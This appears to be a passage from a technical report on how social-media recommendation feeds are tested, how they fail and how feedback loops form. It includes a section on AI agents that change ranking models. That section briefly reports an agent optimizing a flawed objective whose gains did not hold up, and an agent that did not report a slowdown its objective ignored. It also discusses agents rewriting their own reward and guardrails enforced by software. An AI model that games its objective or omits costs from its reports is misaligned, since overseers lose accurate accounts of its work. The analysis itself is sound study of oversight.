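A new snapshot usually resembles the last one, but a new design may behave differently. Companies therefore release new designs in stages, often starting with a shadow test, in which servers send copies of live requests to the new model and discard its answers. Engineers learn whether the model is fast enough, whether features are missing and how far its predictions differ from the old model's. They don't learn how people would react to its feed, because nobody sees it. For example, there is no record of whether a user would have liked a post that only the new model would have shown.

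The new model then goes to perhaps 1 percent of users in a small trial, often called a canary. The trial reveals crashes and large changes in behavior, but not harm to a rare group. Suppose 100,000 people on a network of a billion share a rare language or disability. A 1 percent trial includes about 1,000 of them. If 50 of those would normally stop using the app within a month and the new model causes 10 more to leave, the increase is too small to distinguish from chance within the group, and too small to notice among all 10 million users in the trial.

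Trials can also cause failures. Meta's ad system runs thousands at once, started by thousands of engineers. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, a talk by two Meta reliability engineers (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025), lists three dangers: models that predict badly, outages, and mistakes in assigning users or measuring results. Before a trial begins, an offline validator runs the new model on labeled data, checks its features and estimates its use of computing resources. The validator blocks the trial if it finds a problem.

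Meta then uses a risk score to help decide whether to start the experiment, and extends it region by region with health checks along the way. Each region has its own servers for retrieval, ranking and the auction, so a crash in one leaves the others working. A single region is a poor sample of users, so comparisons of user behavior need random assignment. Meta also has a "Big Red Button" for emergencies. The slides give no figures on how many incidents these measures have prevented.

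### What A/B tests miss

Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and each typically lasts three days to three months. These figures come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Companies care most about results over quarters or years, so they have to estimate those results from short tests.

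Most participants thought that a change that helps in the short run seldom harms in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, two-week and two-month results led to the same launch decision in 95 percent of 200 tests. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tests a year would still decide differently in 500 of them if it waited two months. The participants said reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to signals of content quality.

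| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms, including its demotion of clickbait, for a random group | Activity up after 1 month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed | Activity down after 2 years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above that of the comparison group after 3 months |
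| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time in the app fell | Time in the app was higher after a year |

Engagement results from a test of normal length would have favored removing Facebook's clickbait demotion and rejecting YouTube's demotion of trashy videos. Reversals can be rare across all tests but common in tests of demotions, which matter most for safety. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies quickly end tests with very bad early results and keep few of the others running, so nobody knows how most tests would have turned out if they had run longer.

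Even when the direction is right, the early effect can be much smaller than the final one. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along the usual exponential curve, only 15 percent of it appears after one week (1 − 0.5^(7/30)) and 28 percent after two. If a new ranking will eventually drive away 1 percent of daily users, the loss is only 0.15 percent after one week and 0.28 percent after two, which may look like noise.

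A/B tests also assume that one user's ranking doesn't affect other users, which is false on a social network. Suppose 1 percent of users get a new ranking that leads them to write more hostile replies. About 99 percent of the people who receive those replies are in the comparison group, so the test misses almost all the harm to them. Creators also won't change what they make for 1 percent of their audience, but they may once everyone has the new ranking. Assigning whole communities to one version reduces the first problem but leaves far fewer independent groups to compare.

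The test and comparison groups can also influence each other through the model. If the model learns from everyone's behavior, the test group's behavior partly shapes the comparison group's rankings. Separating the training data avoids this, but the model being tested then learns from less data than it will have after launch. A short test also leaves out people who don't open the app while it runs, and they may be the ones who were already unhappy with the app.

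A perfectly run test can still favor a bad change if it measures the wrong thing. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results worse, people refined their queries more to complete the same task, so a count of searches would have looked good even as people gradually lost confidence and came back less often. One workshop participant noted that even if past tests show that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, a team could raise the first without raising the second by sending users a notification every seven days.

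### Long-term holdout groups

To measure slow effects, a company can keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old ranking for months or years. Facebook's two-year result comes from a holdout whose ranking lacked several quality terms. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a company's short-term measures predict the outcomes it cares about.

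Companies tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes, because engineers have to maintain the old system alongside the new one and holdout users miss out on real improvements. If a group goes without all the launches of a year, its results show their combined effect but not which one caused a problem. Holdout users also see posts by creators who have adapted to the new ranking. If a holdout takes two years to reveal a loss, the harm may already have happened, and the result is mainly useful for the next decision.

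The model can also keep an effect going after its cause has ended. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment with a temporary campaign that was part of a platform's moderation efforts. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher after it ended, which an evaluation that stopped with the campaign would have missed.

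### AI agents that change ranking models

In 2026, several companies described AI agents that do much of the work behind a release. Meta (2026) presented its Ranking Engineer Agent in March. The agent suggests changes to ad-ranking models, starts training runs that can last days, fixes failed runs and analyzes the results. It may work only on the ad-ranking models' code. Engineers review its access rights beforehand, approve its plan and computing budget, and make the final decision. Within those limits, it decides on its own how to handle failures, such as whether to abandon a run when the loss explodes. According to a second post by Meta (2026), the agent also uses KernelEvolve, which writes low-level programs for the chips that run the models.

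Meta reports that three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. This counts proposals, not successful launches. Meta also reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" on six models, but defines neither accuracy nor the baseline. A literal doubling is hard to believe for mature models, where a gain of a fraction of a percent can be worth a launch. Meta may mean that the size of the improvements doubled.

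Later papers from Meta are more specific about errors. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe an agent that stops after every stage so that an engineer can approve, change or end the work. The agent sometimes called functions that didn't exist, and it recommended changes after a single lucky training run. It also mistook server faults for divergence and gave up on good ideas. The system now repeats runs when results vary too much, and breaks results down by group to find users or ads for which the model has become worse.

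Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, tested another agent on the model that suggests searches when a user taps Meta's search bar. In 31 days it completed 1,097 trials and kept 325 changes. The researchers had to replace its first objective, because it rewarded the model for predicting obvious searches and the gains didn't carry over to live use. The new objective was a weighted sum of normalized entropies:

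0.3 × (normalized entropy for clicks) + 0.7 × (normalized entropy for later actions)

This fell from 0.661 to 0.639. In an A/B test of just over a week, the final model raised the number of searches by 0.23 percent, give or take 0.15, though as the Bing case shows, more searches don't necessarily mean more satisfied users. The model also made the page slower to appear, which the agent hadn't reported because its objective covered only prediction quality.

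The agent kept a change if it beat a fresh run of the current model by at least 0.0005, the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. This threshold is low because, if the noise follows a bell curve, about 21 percent of changes that do nothing would pass by luck. The agent accepted 30 percent of the changes it tried. The total improvement was about 45 times the threshold and the live test confirmed a benefit, so the changes work together, but many of the 325 probably contribute nothing. Li and colleagues treat them as steps in a search rather than as proven improvements.

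In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) call a related danger the KEEP ratchet. They built an agent for a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase, where engineers decide which changes go into A/B tests and which reach all users. If a lucky measurement becomes the standard for the next trial, only an even luckier one can replace it, so the recorded scores improve steadily even if the model doesn't. After 100 useless changes, the best score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the true one. Repeating the measurement before accepting a change prevents most of this inflation.

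The agents at YouTube have more freedom. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, report that engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. In between, the agents write the changes, choose which ones to test on live users and stop tests that perform poorly. They run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people run roughly one to ten. One agent can also rewrite the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model is trained to maximize. It added a factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, which raised YouTube's main metric, which the paper doesn't name, by 0.05 percent (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.08).

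Changing the reward is riskier than changing the model's design because it changes the goal the model is trained to pursue. The agent looks for rewards that predict measures of desirable behavior, such as long viewing, so the rewards it finds share those measures' weaknesses. YouTube's instructions to the agent that selects live tests include limits on how far certain metrics may move. A language model can fail to follow instructions, so limits enforced by ordinary software are safer. Zhang and colleagues use such software to read the metrics and control what the agent can change permanently.

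*AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents 12 hours and one GPU to improve strong published recommenders, found that they succeed mostly through engineering refinements and rarely improve the core algorithm. Companies like to stress the agents' new ideas, but the results at Meta partly fit this finding. Li and colleagues list several designs that their team had never tried, but the two largest gains came from adjusting how training treats the labels and how much weight it gives each task.

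Kuaishou has gone furthest in letting an agent judge live tests in a main feed. In *AgentX* (2026), engineers review the agent's ideas before it writes the code, releases the change to a small group of users and analyzes the A/B test. The agent may change only parameters on an approved list. In three weeks, 374 ideas led to 100 live tests and 10 changes fit for release, eight of them in the main feed. Together, the eight raised time in the app by 0.561 percent, about as much as OneRec had. At the usual significance level, two or three of 100 useless changes would look beneficial by chance, so the true gain is probably somewhat lower.

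*AgentX* also describes guardrails, which are metrics that a change should not damage. Severe damage blocks a release. A change that does moderate damage goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of noise, but it also means that reviewers may approve a change that moderately damages a guardrail metric because it raises engagement.

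## Recorded failures of feeds and their safety filters

Even a company that validates every snapshot and tests every change on a few users first will sometimes release something that breaks. Engineers then usually write a postmortem, an internal account of what went wrong and why. Companies rarely publish postmortems, and the best public evidence comes from two Google engineers who reviewed years of them.

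### What breaks in a large system

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Such a pipeline collects data, trains models and delivers them to the serving machines, so when it stops, users get results from an aging model.

Papasian and Underwood asked whether the cause of each outage was specific to machine learning, and whether it came from the pipeline being distributed across many machines. According to the Stanford course notes *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), 60 of the 96 outages, or 62.5 percent, had causes not directly related to machine learning. The notes give the period as 15 years, while the study's title gives it as a decade. Some of the 60 outages were caused by scheduler errors, and others by programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

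McGlohon, a colleague at Google, gives slightly different figures for the same study in *Demystifying ML in Production*, where 30 percent of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems". According to the course notes, 36 outages (37.5 percent) had something to do with machine learning, so perhaps it played only a minor part in some of them. By McGlohon's figures, at least 30 percent of the outages were inherent to neither. Many of these were presumably ordinary mistakes, such as releasing a change without checking it properly.

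These categories describe the causes of failures, and a cause that isn't specific to machine learning, such as a program that attaches data to the wrong users, can still produce a bad prediction. The count includes only outages that someone noticed and wrote up. Subtle drops in quality are the easiest to miss, so the true share of failures specific to machine learning may well be higher.

More recently, Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, analyzed seven years of outages in unnamed machine-learning services that billions of people use directly. Yim mainly aimed to forecast the number of outages, but also broke down the causes for the last three years.

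| Root cause | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 18.6% |
| Data | 11.3% |
| Migration | 9.0% |
| Capacity | 4.5% |
| Client | 3.1% |
| Machine learning | 2.9% |
| Database | 2.3% |
| Frontend | 0.8% |
| None of these | about 57% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some outages had several causes. Experiments are the most common of the eight types, which fits the warning from Meta's engineers that trials can themselves cause failures. But Yim doesn't explain what counts as an experiment outage, and more than half of the outages fit none of the eight.

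Machine learning's 2.9 percent isn't directly comparable to the 30 percent or more at Google, because the two studies classify failures differently. Yim counts data problems separately from machine learning. Together, the two categories account for up to 14.2 percent of all outages, or about a third of those with a known type. That third is close to Google's figure, but probably by coincidence, since the Google study counted badly joined data as a non-ML problem. Both studies do suggest that a team that monitors only its models will miss most failures.

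Yim also found that 5 of the 15 main components caused about 77 percent of the outages, and that outages became much rarer after the first 40 months. The paper gives only proportions, so the later outage rate is unknown.

### YouTube's empty home page

At about 7:50 p.m. Eastern time on February 17, 2026, videos disappeared from YouTube's home page. The fault also affected the mobile app, YouTube Music and YouTube Kids. Visitors saw an error message or a message asking them to come back later. Complaints began to fall after around 90 minutes, according to TechRadar's *YouTube was down* (2026), and YouTube announced the same evening that the fault was fully fixed.

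*Major outage on YouTube website* (RNZ, 2026) quotes YouTube's statement that "an issue with our recommendations system" had kept videos from appearing. YouTube restored the home page first and then worked on the rest. Tom's Guide (2026) noted that the company had given no specifics about what brought the system down.

Some users got around the fault by watching videos through their subscriptions, according to FOX 13 News' *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026). A list of new videos from channels a user has chosen doesn't need a model to pick them, so the stored videos and the player were probably working, which supports YouTube's account. The home page also seems to have had no working fallback. A stored list of popular videos would have filled it, so either YouTube had no such list for this situation or the same fault disabled it.

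Almost any of the causes in the studies above could explain this outage. A bad configuration file, a failed data store, overloaded servers or a safety filter that rejected every video would all leave the page empty. Google's engineers published a scheme for classifying outages, but nobody outside the company can say which category this one belongs in.

The size of the outage is also uncertain. Arámburo and Nair (2026) write in a Reuters report that US complaints on Downdetector, a website where people report faults, peaked at more than 320,000. They add that the number of people affected may differ because Downdetector counts only those who file a report. YouTube has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. An outage that hit a tenth of them could produce a similar number of reports to one that hit all of them, if it annoyed people more or happened at a busier hour.

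### TikTok's power failure

On January 25, 2026, three weeks before the YouTube outage, TikTok began to malfunction in the United States. Its main feed, For You, still showed videos, but many users complained that it had become generic or repetitive. Others uploaded videos that stayed at zero views.

The disruption began only days after a new American joint venture took over TikTok's US business. The venture planned to retrain the recommendation model on US users' data. Many people suspected that the new owners were suppressing political videos, especially those critical of the government's immigration raids, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The joint venture said that a power failure at a US data center had caused the disruption. It later added that the view counts of zero were a display error caused by slow server responses, and that the real counts were safe.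 The disruption lasted for days.

A power failure can plausibly explain both symptoms. If the machines that store users' histories are down, the feed may have to use a generic fallback. An outage affects new videos most because they have to pass through storage, classifiers and the retrieval index before anyone can see them. But the company hasn't described this chain of events in enough detail for anyone to check it.

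Such a fault is hard to distinguish from censorship because in both cases an individual creator sees only a video that nobody watches. Comparing groups of videos would give better evidence. Suppose 1,000 political videos and 1,000 cooking videos were uploaded in the same hours. If 400 of each got no views, that would point to a general fault. If 400 political videos but only 50 cooking videos got no views, a power failure alone would be a poor explanation. However, political videos might fail more often for an innocent reason, such as an overloaded classifier that checks them more thoroughly. Confirming that a power failure happened also wouldn't rule out deliberate suppression.

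Engineers inside a company can also misread such symptoms. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes a fictional online yarn shop where customers complain of "weird" results and revenue falls. The staff first suspect a broken or outdated model, but the model is working normally. The weather has turned warm and customers want lighter yarn, which the model can't recommend because the shop's best supplier has run out of it.

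### How filters and demotions work

A feed that keeps running after its safety filters stop working is more dangerous than one that shows an empty page, because harmful posts can get through. Companies build these filters into the ranking process since people can't review every new post in time.

A classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labeled, estimates the probability that a post shows, for example, graphic violence. If the probability is above a high threshold, the system excludes the post from recommendations or deletes it. If the probability is between a lower threshold and the high one, the post remains eligible, but the system demotes it by multiplying its score by a number below 1. Human judgments can also trigger a demotion. For instance, Facebook has demoted posts that outside fact-checkers rated false.

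Services demote some videos instead of excluding them because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of 10 million new videos is violent, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the violent ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 9,500 violent videos and 99,900 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged videos are harmless. Excluding them all would be unfair to many creators. If the service demotes the doubtful ones, a harmless video loses only part of its audience.

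A demotion works only if one number, the multiplier applied to a post's score, is correct and arrives on time. With X's August weights, post A scored 0.10 and post B scored 0.18. Suppose post C, a false but gripping story, scores 0.30 before demotion, and the multiplier for such posts is 0.2.

| State of the demotion | Score of post C | Order of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 | B, A, C |
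| Lost | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | C, B, A |
| Reversed | 0.30 ÷ 0.2 = 1.50 | C, B, A |

If the multiplier is lost, the false story moves from last place to first. Losing a demotion does the most damage with posts that people find hard to ignore, like C, because they score highly on everything else. A reversed multiplier, for example when a program divides where it should multiply, is worse. The feed's other adjustments can sometimes hide a lost multiplier. If C comes from a stranger and is that author's second post in the list, X's rules cut its score without the multiplier from 0.30 to about 0.14, below post B. With the multiplier reversed, they would cut its score only from 1.50 to about 0.70, and C would still come first.

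A multiplier meant to demote a post can also raise it if the post's score is negative, without any change to the code that applies it. Suppose many people would report a post, and the value function scores it at −0.10. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −0.02, which is higher, so the post moves up. X's code avoids this by raising all negative totals to just above zero.

Other faults arise when the classifier no longer matches the rule that uses its output. An improved classifier may give violent videos a score of 0.7 where the old one gave 0.9. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the filter lets all of these videos through, even though the new classifier separates violent videos from harmless ones as well as the old one did. Engineers have to adjust the threshold whenever they replace the classifier.

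Platforms also have to decide what happens when a classifier doesn't respond in time. If the software treats a missing result as zero, it will recommend violent videos during an outage. If it holds back every video without a result, new uploads get no views, and their creators may well suspect censorship. Holding videos back is usually safer for viewers, but in a long outage it would silence everyone who posts, including people reporting an emergency.

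### Facebook's lost demotions

On March 31, 2022, The Verge reported the best-documented failure of this kind, based on an internal Facebook report it had obtained. In October 2021, engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, Facebook's main feed. Facebook should have reduced the reach of posts from accounts that had repeatedly spread false claims, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

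According to the internal report, the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible harm. Facebook's systems also failed to demote some probable nudity and violence, as well as Russian state media, which the company had promised to demote after the invasion of Ukraine. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

Meta confirmed that a software bug had caused "inconsistencies" in demotion on five occasions, but said The Verge had greatly overstated the effect. It said the increases were small and temporary, and that the bug affected very few views because most posts don't qualify for demotion. It also said its other protections, such as fact-checking labels and the deletion of posts that broke its rules, had kept working.

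Both accounts can be true. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 in every 1,000 views normally go to posts that Facebook wants to demote. A 30 percent rise brings this to 6.5. Even if half of all views passed through a faulty ranking step, only 1.5 in 1,000 would change in this way, and most people wouldn't notice. But on a network with 10 billion views a day, that would be 15 million more daily views of such posts. Meta never published the real figures, so its description of "small" can't be checked.

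Facebook also didn't explain what the bug did. It seems more likely to have dropped the demotion from some requests than to have reversed it. If the demotion normally halves a post's views, losing it completely would double them, and reversing it would raise them even more. Views rose by at most 30 percent and the surge kept returning, both of which fit an intermittent fault.

Engineers often end an incident by undoing the latest change, without understanding what went wrong. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that code bugs caused 21.5 percent of severe incidents in Microsoft's services for chatbots and similar models, but only 7.6 percent of the remedies changed the code. Under time pressure, engineers preferred quicker measures such as a rollback. A rollback doesn't work for a bug that has been in the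 system for two years, because engineers can't return the whole feed to its 2019 version. This helps explain the long search for the cause.

A machine-learning system's behavior depends on the serving program, the model and the data together, so it is hard to know which of them to restore, as Murphy and Underwood point out in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*. *AURA* (2026) describes AI agents that can speed up the search by examining a recommender's sessions, code and training data and suggesting which component caused a problem. The paper calls these suggestions "root-cause hypotheses", and engineers verify them before changing anything.

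### Violent videos on Instagram

In late February 2025, Instagram users around the world complained that Reels was showing them shootings, fatal accidents and dead bodies, often one video after another. Some had set Instagram's sensitive-content control to its strictest level. On February 27, Meta apologized and said it had fixed "an error" that had caused some users to see videos the system should not have recommended.

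Meta didn't disclose what the error was, when it began, or how many people saw the videos. It had relaxed some of its moderation rules in January, and many users suspected a connection, which the company denied.

CNBC found that several of the videos carried a "Sensitive Content" warning. If they had the warning before the system recommended them, a classifier or a reviewer had already identified them as sensitive, and the later step that should have excluded them failed. A changed threshold or a setting that never reached the ranking servers would cause this. But Meta may have added the warnings only after people complained, in which case the classifier itself may have failed.

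Reels is especially vulnerable to a fault like this because most of its videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow, so almost the entire supply depends on the recommendation filter. A broken filter can do only limited damage in a feed of friends' posts, since few people have friends who post videos of killings. A fault is the better explanation here because the wave was sudden and Meta apologized, although a ranking system can also recommend harmful videos when it works as designed.

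### Who noticed, and what the companies explained

The four incidents became public in quite different ways.

| Incident | What an affected user could see | Time to detection | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2026 | An empty page | Minutes | The failed system, the same evening, but no cause |
| TikTok, 2026 | An odd feed, uploads with no views | Less than a day | A power failure, with little detail on how it affected the feed |
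| Facebook, 2021–22 | Slightly more bad posts, with no sign of a fault | Unknown; five months from the first alarm to the fix | "A software bug", after a leak |
| Instagram, 2025 | Shocking videos | Unknown; Meta gave no start time | "An error" |

Thousands of people report an empty page within minutes, so detecting one doesn't require a monitoring system. Users also recognize a violent video easily, but each person who sees one may think it was bad luck until others report the same. When the system fails to demote a post, users find it almost impossible to notice, because nobody scrolling through Facebook in October 2021 could have known that a post in third place should have been in thirtieth.

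Facebook's engineers found the problem because the company tracked how many views misinformation received. But in a 2024 survey cited by Murphy and Underwood, half of the machine-learning practitioners surveyed didn't monitor how well their models performed in live use. Underwood observed in 2021 that many incidents are "detected first in public" because model quality is so hard to monitor.

Microsoft has had the same difficulty with chatbots and similar services. Chen and colleagues found that customers or engineers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in these services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Users often had to report the incidents in which a model gave bad answers. The automatic alarms also had a higher false-alarm rate, at 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent. Incidents took about 70 percent longer to resolve, partly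 because reports from people often went to the wrong team first. Almost half of the chatbots and similar services were still in development or preview, so some of the gap may close as they mature.

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, report a better result from another Microsoft study. Automatic monitors detected about 74 percent of 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. But these were mostly open failures. About 60 percent arose in the software that runs the models, often because a request took too long, and in roughly three quarters of all incidents the servers returned a standard error code. Monitors can easily count error codes, but a feed whose demotions have stopped working doesn't return any.

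User complaints also come too late when a safety filter fails. An empty YouTube home page wastes a few minutes of a user's time, but a child who sees a killing on Instagram has been harmed before anyone can complain. Safety filters therefore need their own alarms, such as a continuous count of the posts each filter excludes. If a filter normally excludes 2 percent of candidate posts and suddenly excludes none, engineers can find out before users do. A count wouldn't reveal a filter that excludes the usual number of posts but picks the wrong ones, so the company can also keep a set of known violent videos and regularly test whether the live system would recommend them.

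### Why nobody outside can count these failures

These four incidents are almost no help in estimating how often feeds fail, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of serious failures becomes public. If half do, four known cases would suggest about eight in total. If one in a hundred do, they would suggest about 400. The public learned of the Facebook case only because someone leaked a document. The share surely differs between types of failure, so the even split here between availability and safety failures doesn't mean that the two are equally common.

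The companies could publish the missing numbers but choose not to. Yim gives every count as a fraction of an undisclosed total. Chen and colleagues write that company policy required them to hide the actual figures, and they give even repair times in unnamed "time units". Readers can compare how common different causes are, but they can't tell whether a service has ten outages a year or a thousand.

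Cloud providers publish reports of their failures for paying customers, who have much more leverage than the users of a free feed, yet even these reports often leave out the cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined one year of reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. In 122 cases, or 45.69 percent, the report gave no root cause. Amazon's cloud service gave one for only 2.1 percent of its events.

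Public complaints are a poor measure of feed failures. A notice on Google's help forum about problems with recommendations on YouTube's home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed, drew 1,860 replies and 6,631 upvotes. These counts show that something annoyed people, but not how many users had the problem or how serious it was. Complaints also miss people who close the app and include people who dislike a feed that is working normally.

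Companies don't agree on what counts as a failure either. Yim includes only incidents that staff rated medium or worse on a scale from negligible to huge. Facebook internally treated its lost demotions as one of the most serious kinds of incident, but told the public that they had no meaningful long-term effect. Two companies with identical faults could publish very different totals, and the one that searched harder for problems would probably appear less reliable.

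Outsiders could collect their own data by recruiting volunteers to share what their feeds show them. A panel of 1,000 people would have caught the YouTube outage within minutes. But if a fault reached only 1 in 10,000 users at random, the chance that the panel included any of them would be just under 10 percent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). To detect Facebook's failure this way, researchers would also have needed to know which posts Facebook meant to demote, and Facebook doesn't publish that list. With the list, they could easily have noticed the change. If the panel saw 200,000 posts a day and Facebook meant to demote 1,000 of them, a 30 percent rise would bring that number to 1,300.

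## How engagement ranking creates feedback loops

A feed can also get worse while every server, model and filter works as designed, because the posts a model selects today determine what it can learn tomorrow. These feedback loops can involve the training data, users' tastes, creators' work, or the difference between what people click on and what they want. The loops overlap in a live feed, but they need different remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

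### The data loop

A ranking model learns mainly from posts that it, or an earlier version, selected. Suppose two posts are equally good, and each gets a click from 10 percent of the people who see it. Users see the first slot on every visit but scroll down to the second on only 40 percent of visits. The table shows the result after 1,000 visits.

| | Post in first slot | Post in second slot |
|---|---|---|
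| Times seen | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Clicks per visit | 10% | 4% |
| Clicks ÷ chance of being seen | 100 ÷ 1 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 |

The log usually records which posts the server sent, but not which ones the user looked at. A model trained on clicks per visit therefore rates the first post more than twice as good as the other and keeps it on top, so the next 1,000 visits produce the same misleading evidence. More data doesn't reduce the error. After a million visits, the first post has 100,000 clicks and the other has 40,000, so the model still rates the first more than twice as good.

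The last row of the table corrects the error using a method that Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) developed for search engines in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. Each click counts as 1 divided by the chance that the user saw the slot, so a click in the second slot counts as 2.5. They proved that the correction is right on average if users have some chance of seeing every relevant result and that chance depends only on things the system records. The method substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

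Engineers can correct for a post's position by dividing its clicks by the chance that users see its slot, but a wrong estimate of that chance creates a new bias. Suppose two posts are equally good, and the one in the first slot, which users always see, gets 100 clicks. If users see the second slot on half of all visits, the post there gets 50 clicks. Dividing by 0.5 correctly gives 100, but dividing by a mistaken estimate of 0.4 gives 125, which makes the second post look better than the first. Joachims and colleagues estimated these chances with a small experiment that moved randomly chosen lower results to the top and compared click rates, so some users temporarily got worse rankings.

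The correction also magnifies noise. In a slot that users see on 1 percent of visits, the same post would get about one click in 1,000 visits, and that click would count as 100. With two clicks the estimate is 200, and with none it is zero. Engineers can cap the multiplier, but this brings back some of the bias.

LinkedIn uses a learned version of the correction in its feed. According to *Isotonic Layer* (2026), users took 15.2 percent fewer actions at position 6 than the old model predicted, and 4.8 percent fewer than the corrected model did. The ratio of predicted to actual actions therefore fell from about 1.18 to 1.05. According to the paper, this ratio alone doesn't prove that a model has become less biased.

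On Instagram, a user's predicted chance of liking a post depends heavily on how often that user likes anything. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two. Removing this influence from the ranking isn't always right. Suppose one person likes 40 percent of all posts and has a predicted chance of 44 percent for this one, while another likes 1 percent and has a predicted chance of 5 percent. Both predictions are 4 percentage points above the person's usual rate. If the value function uses only the raw predictions, likes count for far more in the first person's feed than in the second's. If it uses only the 4-point difference, it ignores that the first person really does like a lot of posts.

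Instagram therefore keeps both parts and gives each its own weight:

score = Σ (weight₁ × prediction + weight₂ × excess over the usual rate)

In live tests of six such terms, the two-part version did better than either part alone in 11 of 13 comparisons, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The same argument applies when the usual rate is a post's popularity among all viewers. A widely liked post may have succeeded partly because of earlier exposure, but people may also like it because it's good.

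### Exploration and what it costs

No correction can help a post that has no chance of being seen, because it would require dividing zero clicks by zero. The system therefore has to show some posts that the model doesn't yet rank highly, a practice engineers call exploration.

New posts need it most. At Pinterest, a site where people collect images, ranking models tended to underestimate new content and overestimate old content. The feed then showed fewer new images, so the next model had even fewer examples of them. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, report that giving extra weight to the few existing examples wasn't enough. Pinterest adds a bonus to the score that shrinks as an image gets more views:

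bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × views)

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.01, an image with no views gets a bonus of 0.02. The bonus falls to 0.01 after 300 views and 0.002 after 9,900, when the image's ranking depends mostly on its past engagement. In search, Pinterest also scales the bonus by relevance, so that a new picture of a sofa doesn't appear in results for wedding cakes.

A bonus in the last stage doesn't help images that earlier stages have already dropped, so Pinterest made changes throughout the ranking process. During training, it randomly hides items' engagement history so that the model relies more on what an image shows. Views of new content have risen 350 percent since 2024. The number of providers with more than a set share of the site's engagement nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

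Exploration usually reduces engagement at first, because the system gives up slots that it could have filled with proven posts. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that users spent 0.12 percent less time on a platform with billions of users, while the number of different items they saw each day rose by 4 to 7.2 percent. Careless exploration reduces engagement more. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) describes a common method that starts by assuming a new item has a 50 percent chance of success, which wastes many views on bad items when good ones are rare. Zhao tested more realistic starting assumptions on the gaming platform Roblox and found better items with fewer wasted views.

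An ordinary A/B test captures the downside of exploration but misses most of the benefit, because the shared model soon recommends videos discovered through the test group to the comparison group too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this at Google by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users get recommendations from 5 percent of the videos with exploration, and another 5 percent of users get recommendations from a separate 5 percent without it.

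The researchers counted a video's successes only after its exploration phase had ended. With exploration, the number of videos that drew more than 100 positive reactions within a week rose by 119 percent, and the number that drew more than 10 million within three months rose by 54 percent. So the system had been missing future hits as well as niche videos. In a separate four-week test, the researchers hid a random part of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Satisfaction here is a model's prediction of survey answers, not a direct measure of what people felt.

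Taobao's ranking model gives high scores to many items that don't fit on the screen, and the system normally discards these scores. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes how the shopping site increases variety by storing these items and offering them again later, which adds less than 1 percent to response time. But the same model chose them, so this method can't recover an item that the model wrongly scored low. The paper sensibly advises engineers to check first how well their model is calibrated on unfamiliar content.

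The data loop can also keep an old model in use when a better one is available. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a new model in a small trial learns mostly from data that the current model produced. The trial therefore tends to favor the current model, and the company may reject a new one that would have done better with all users' traffic.

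### The user loop

Recommendations can change the people who receive them. Someone who gets cooking videos every day may come to love cooking, or may just get into the habit of watching. In both cases, later clicks confirm a prediction that helped cause them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

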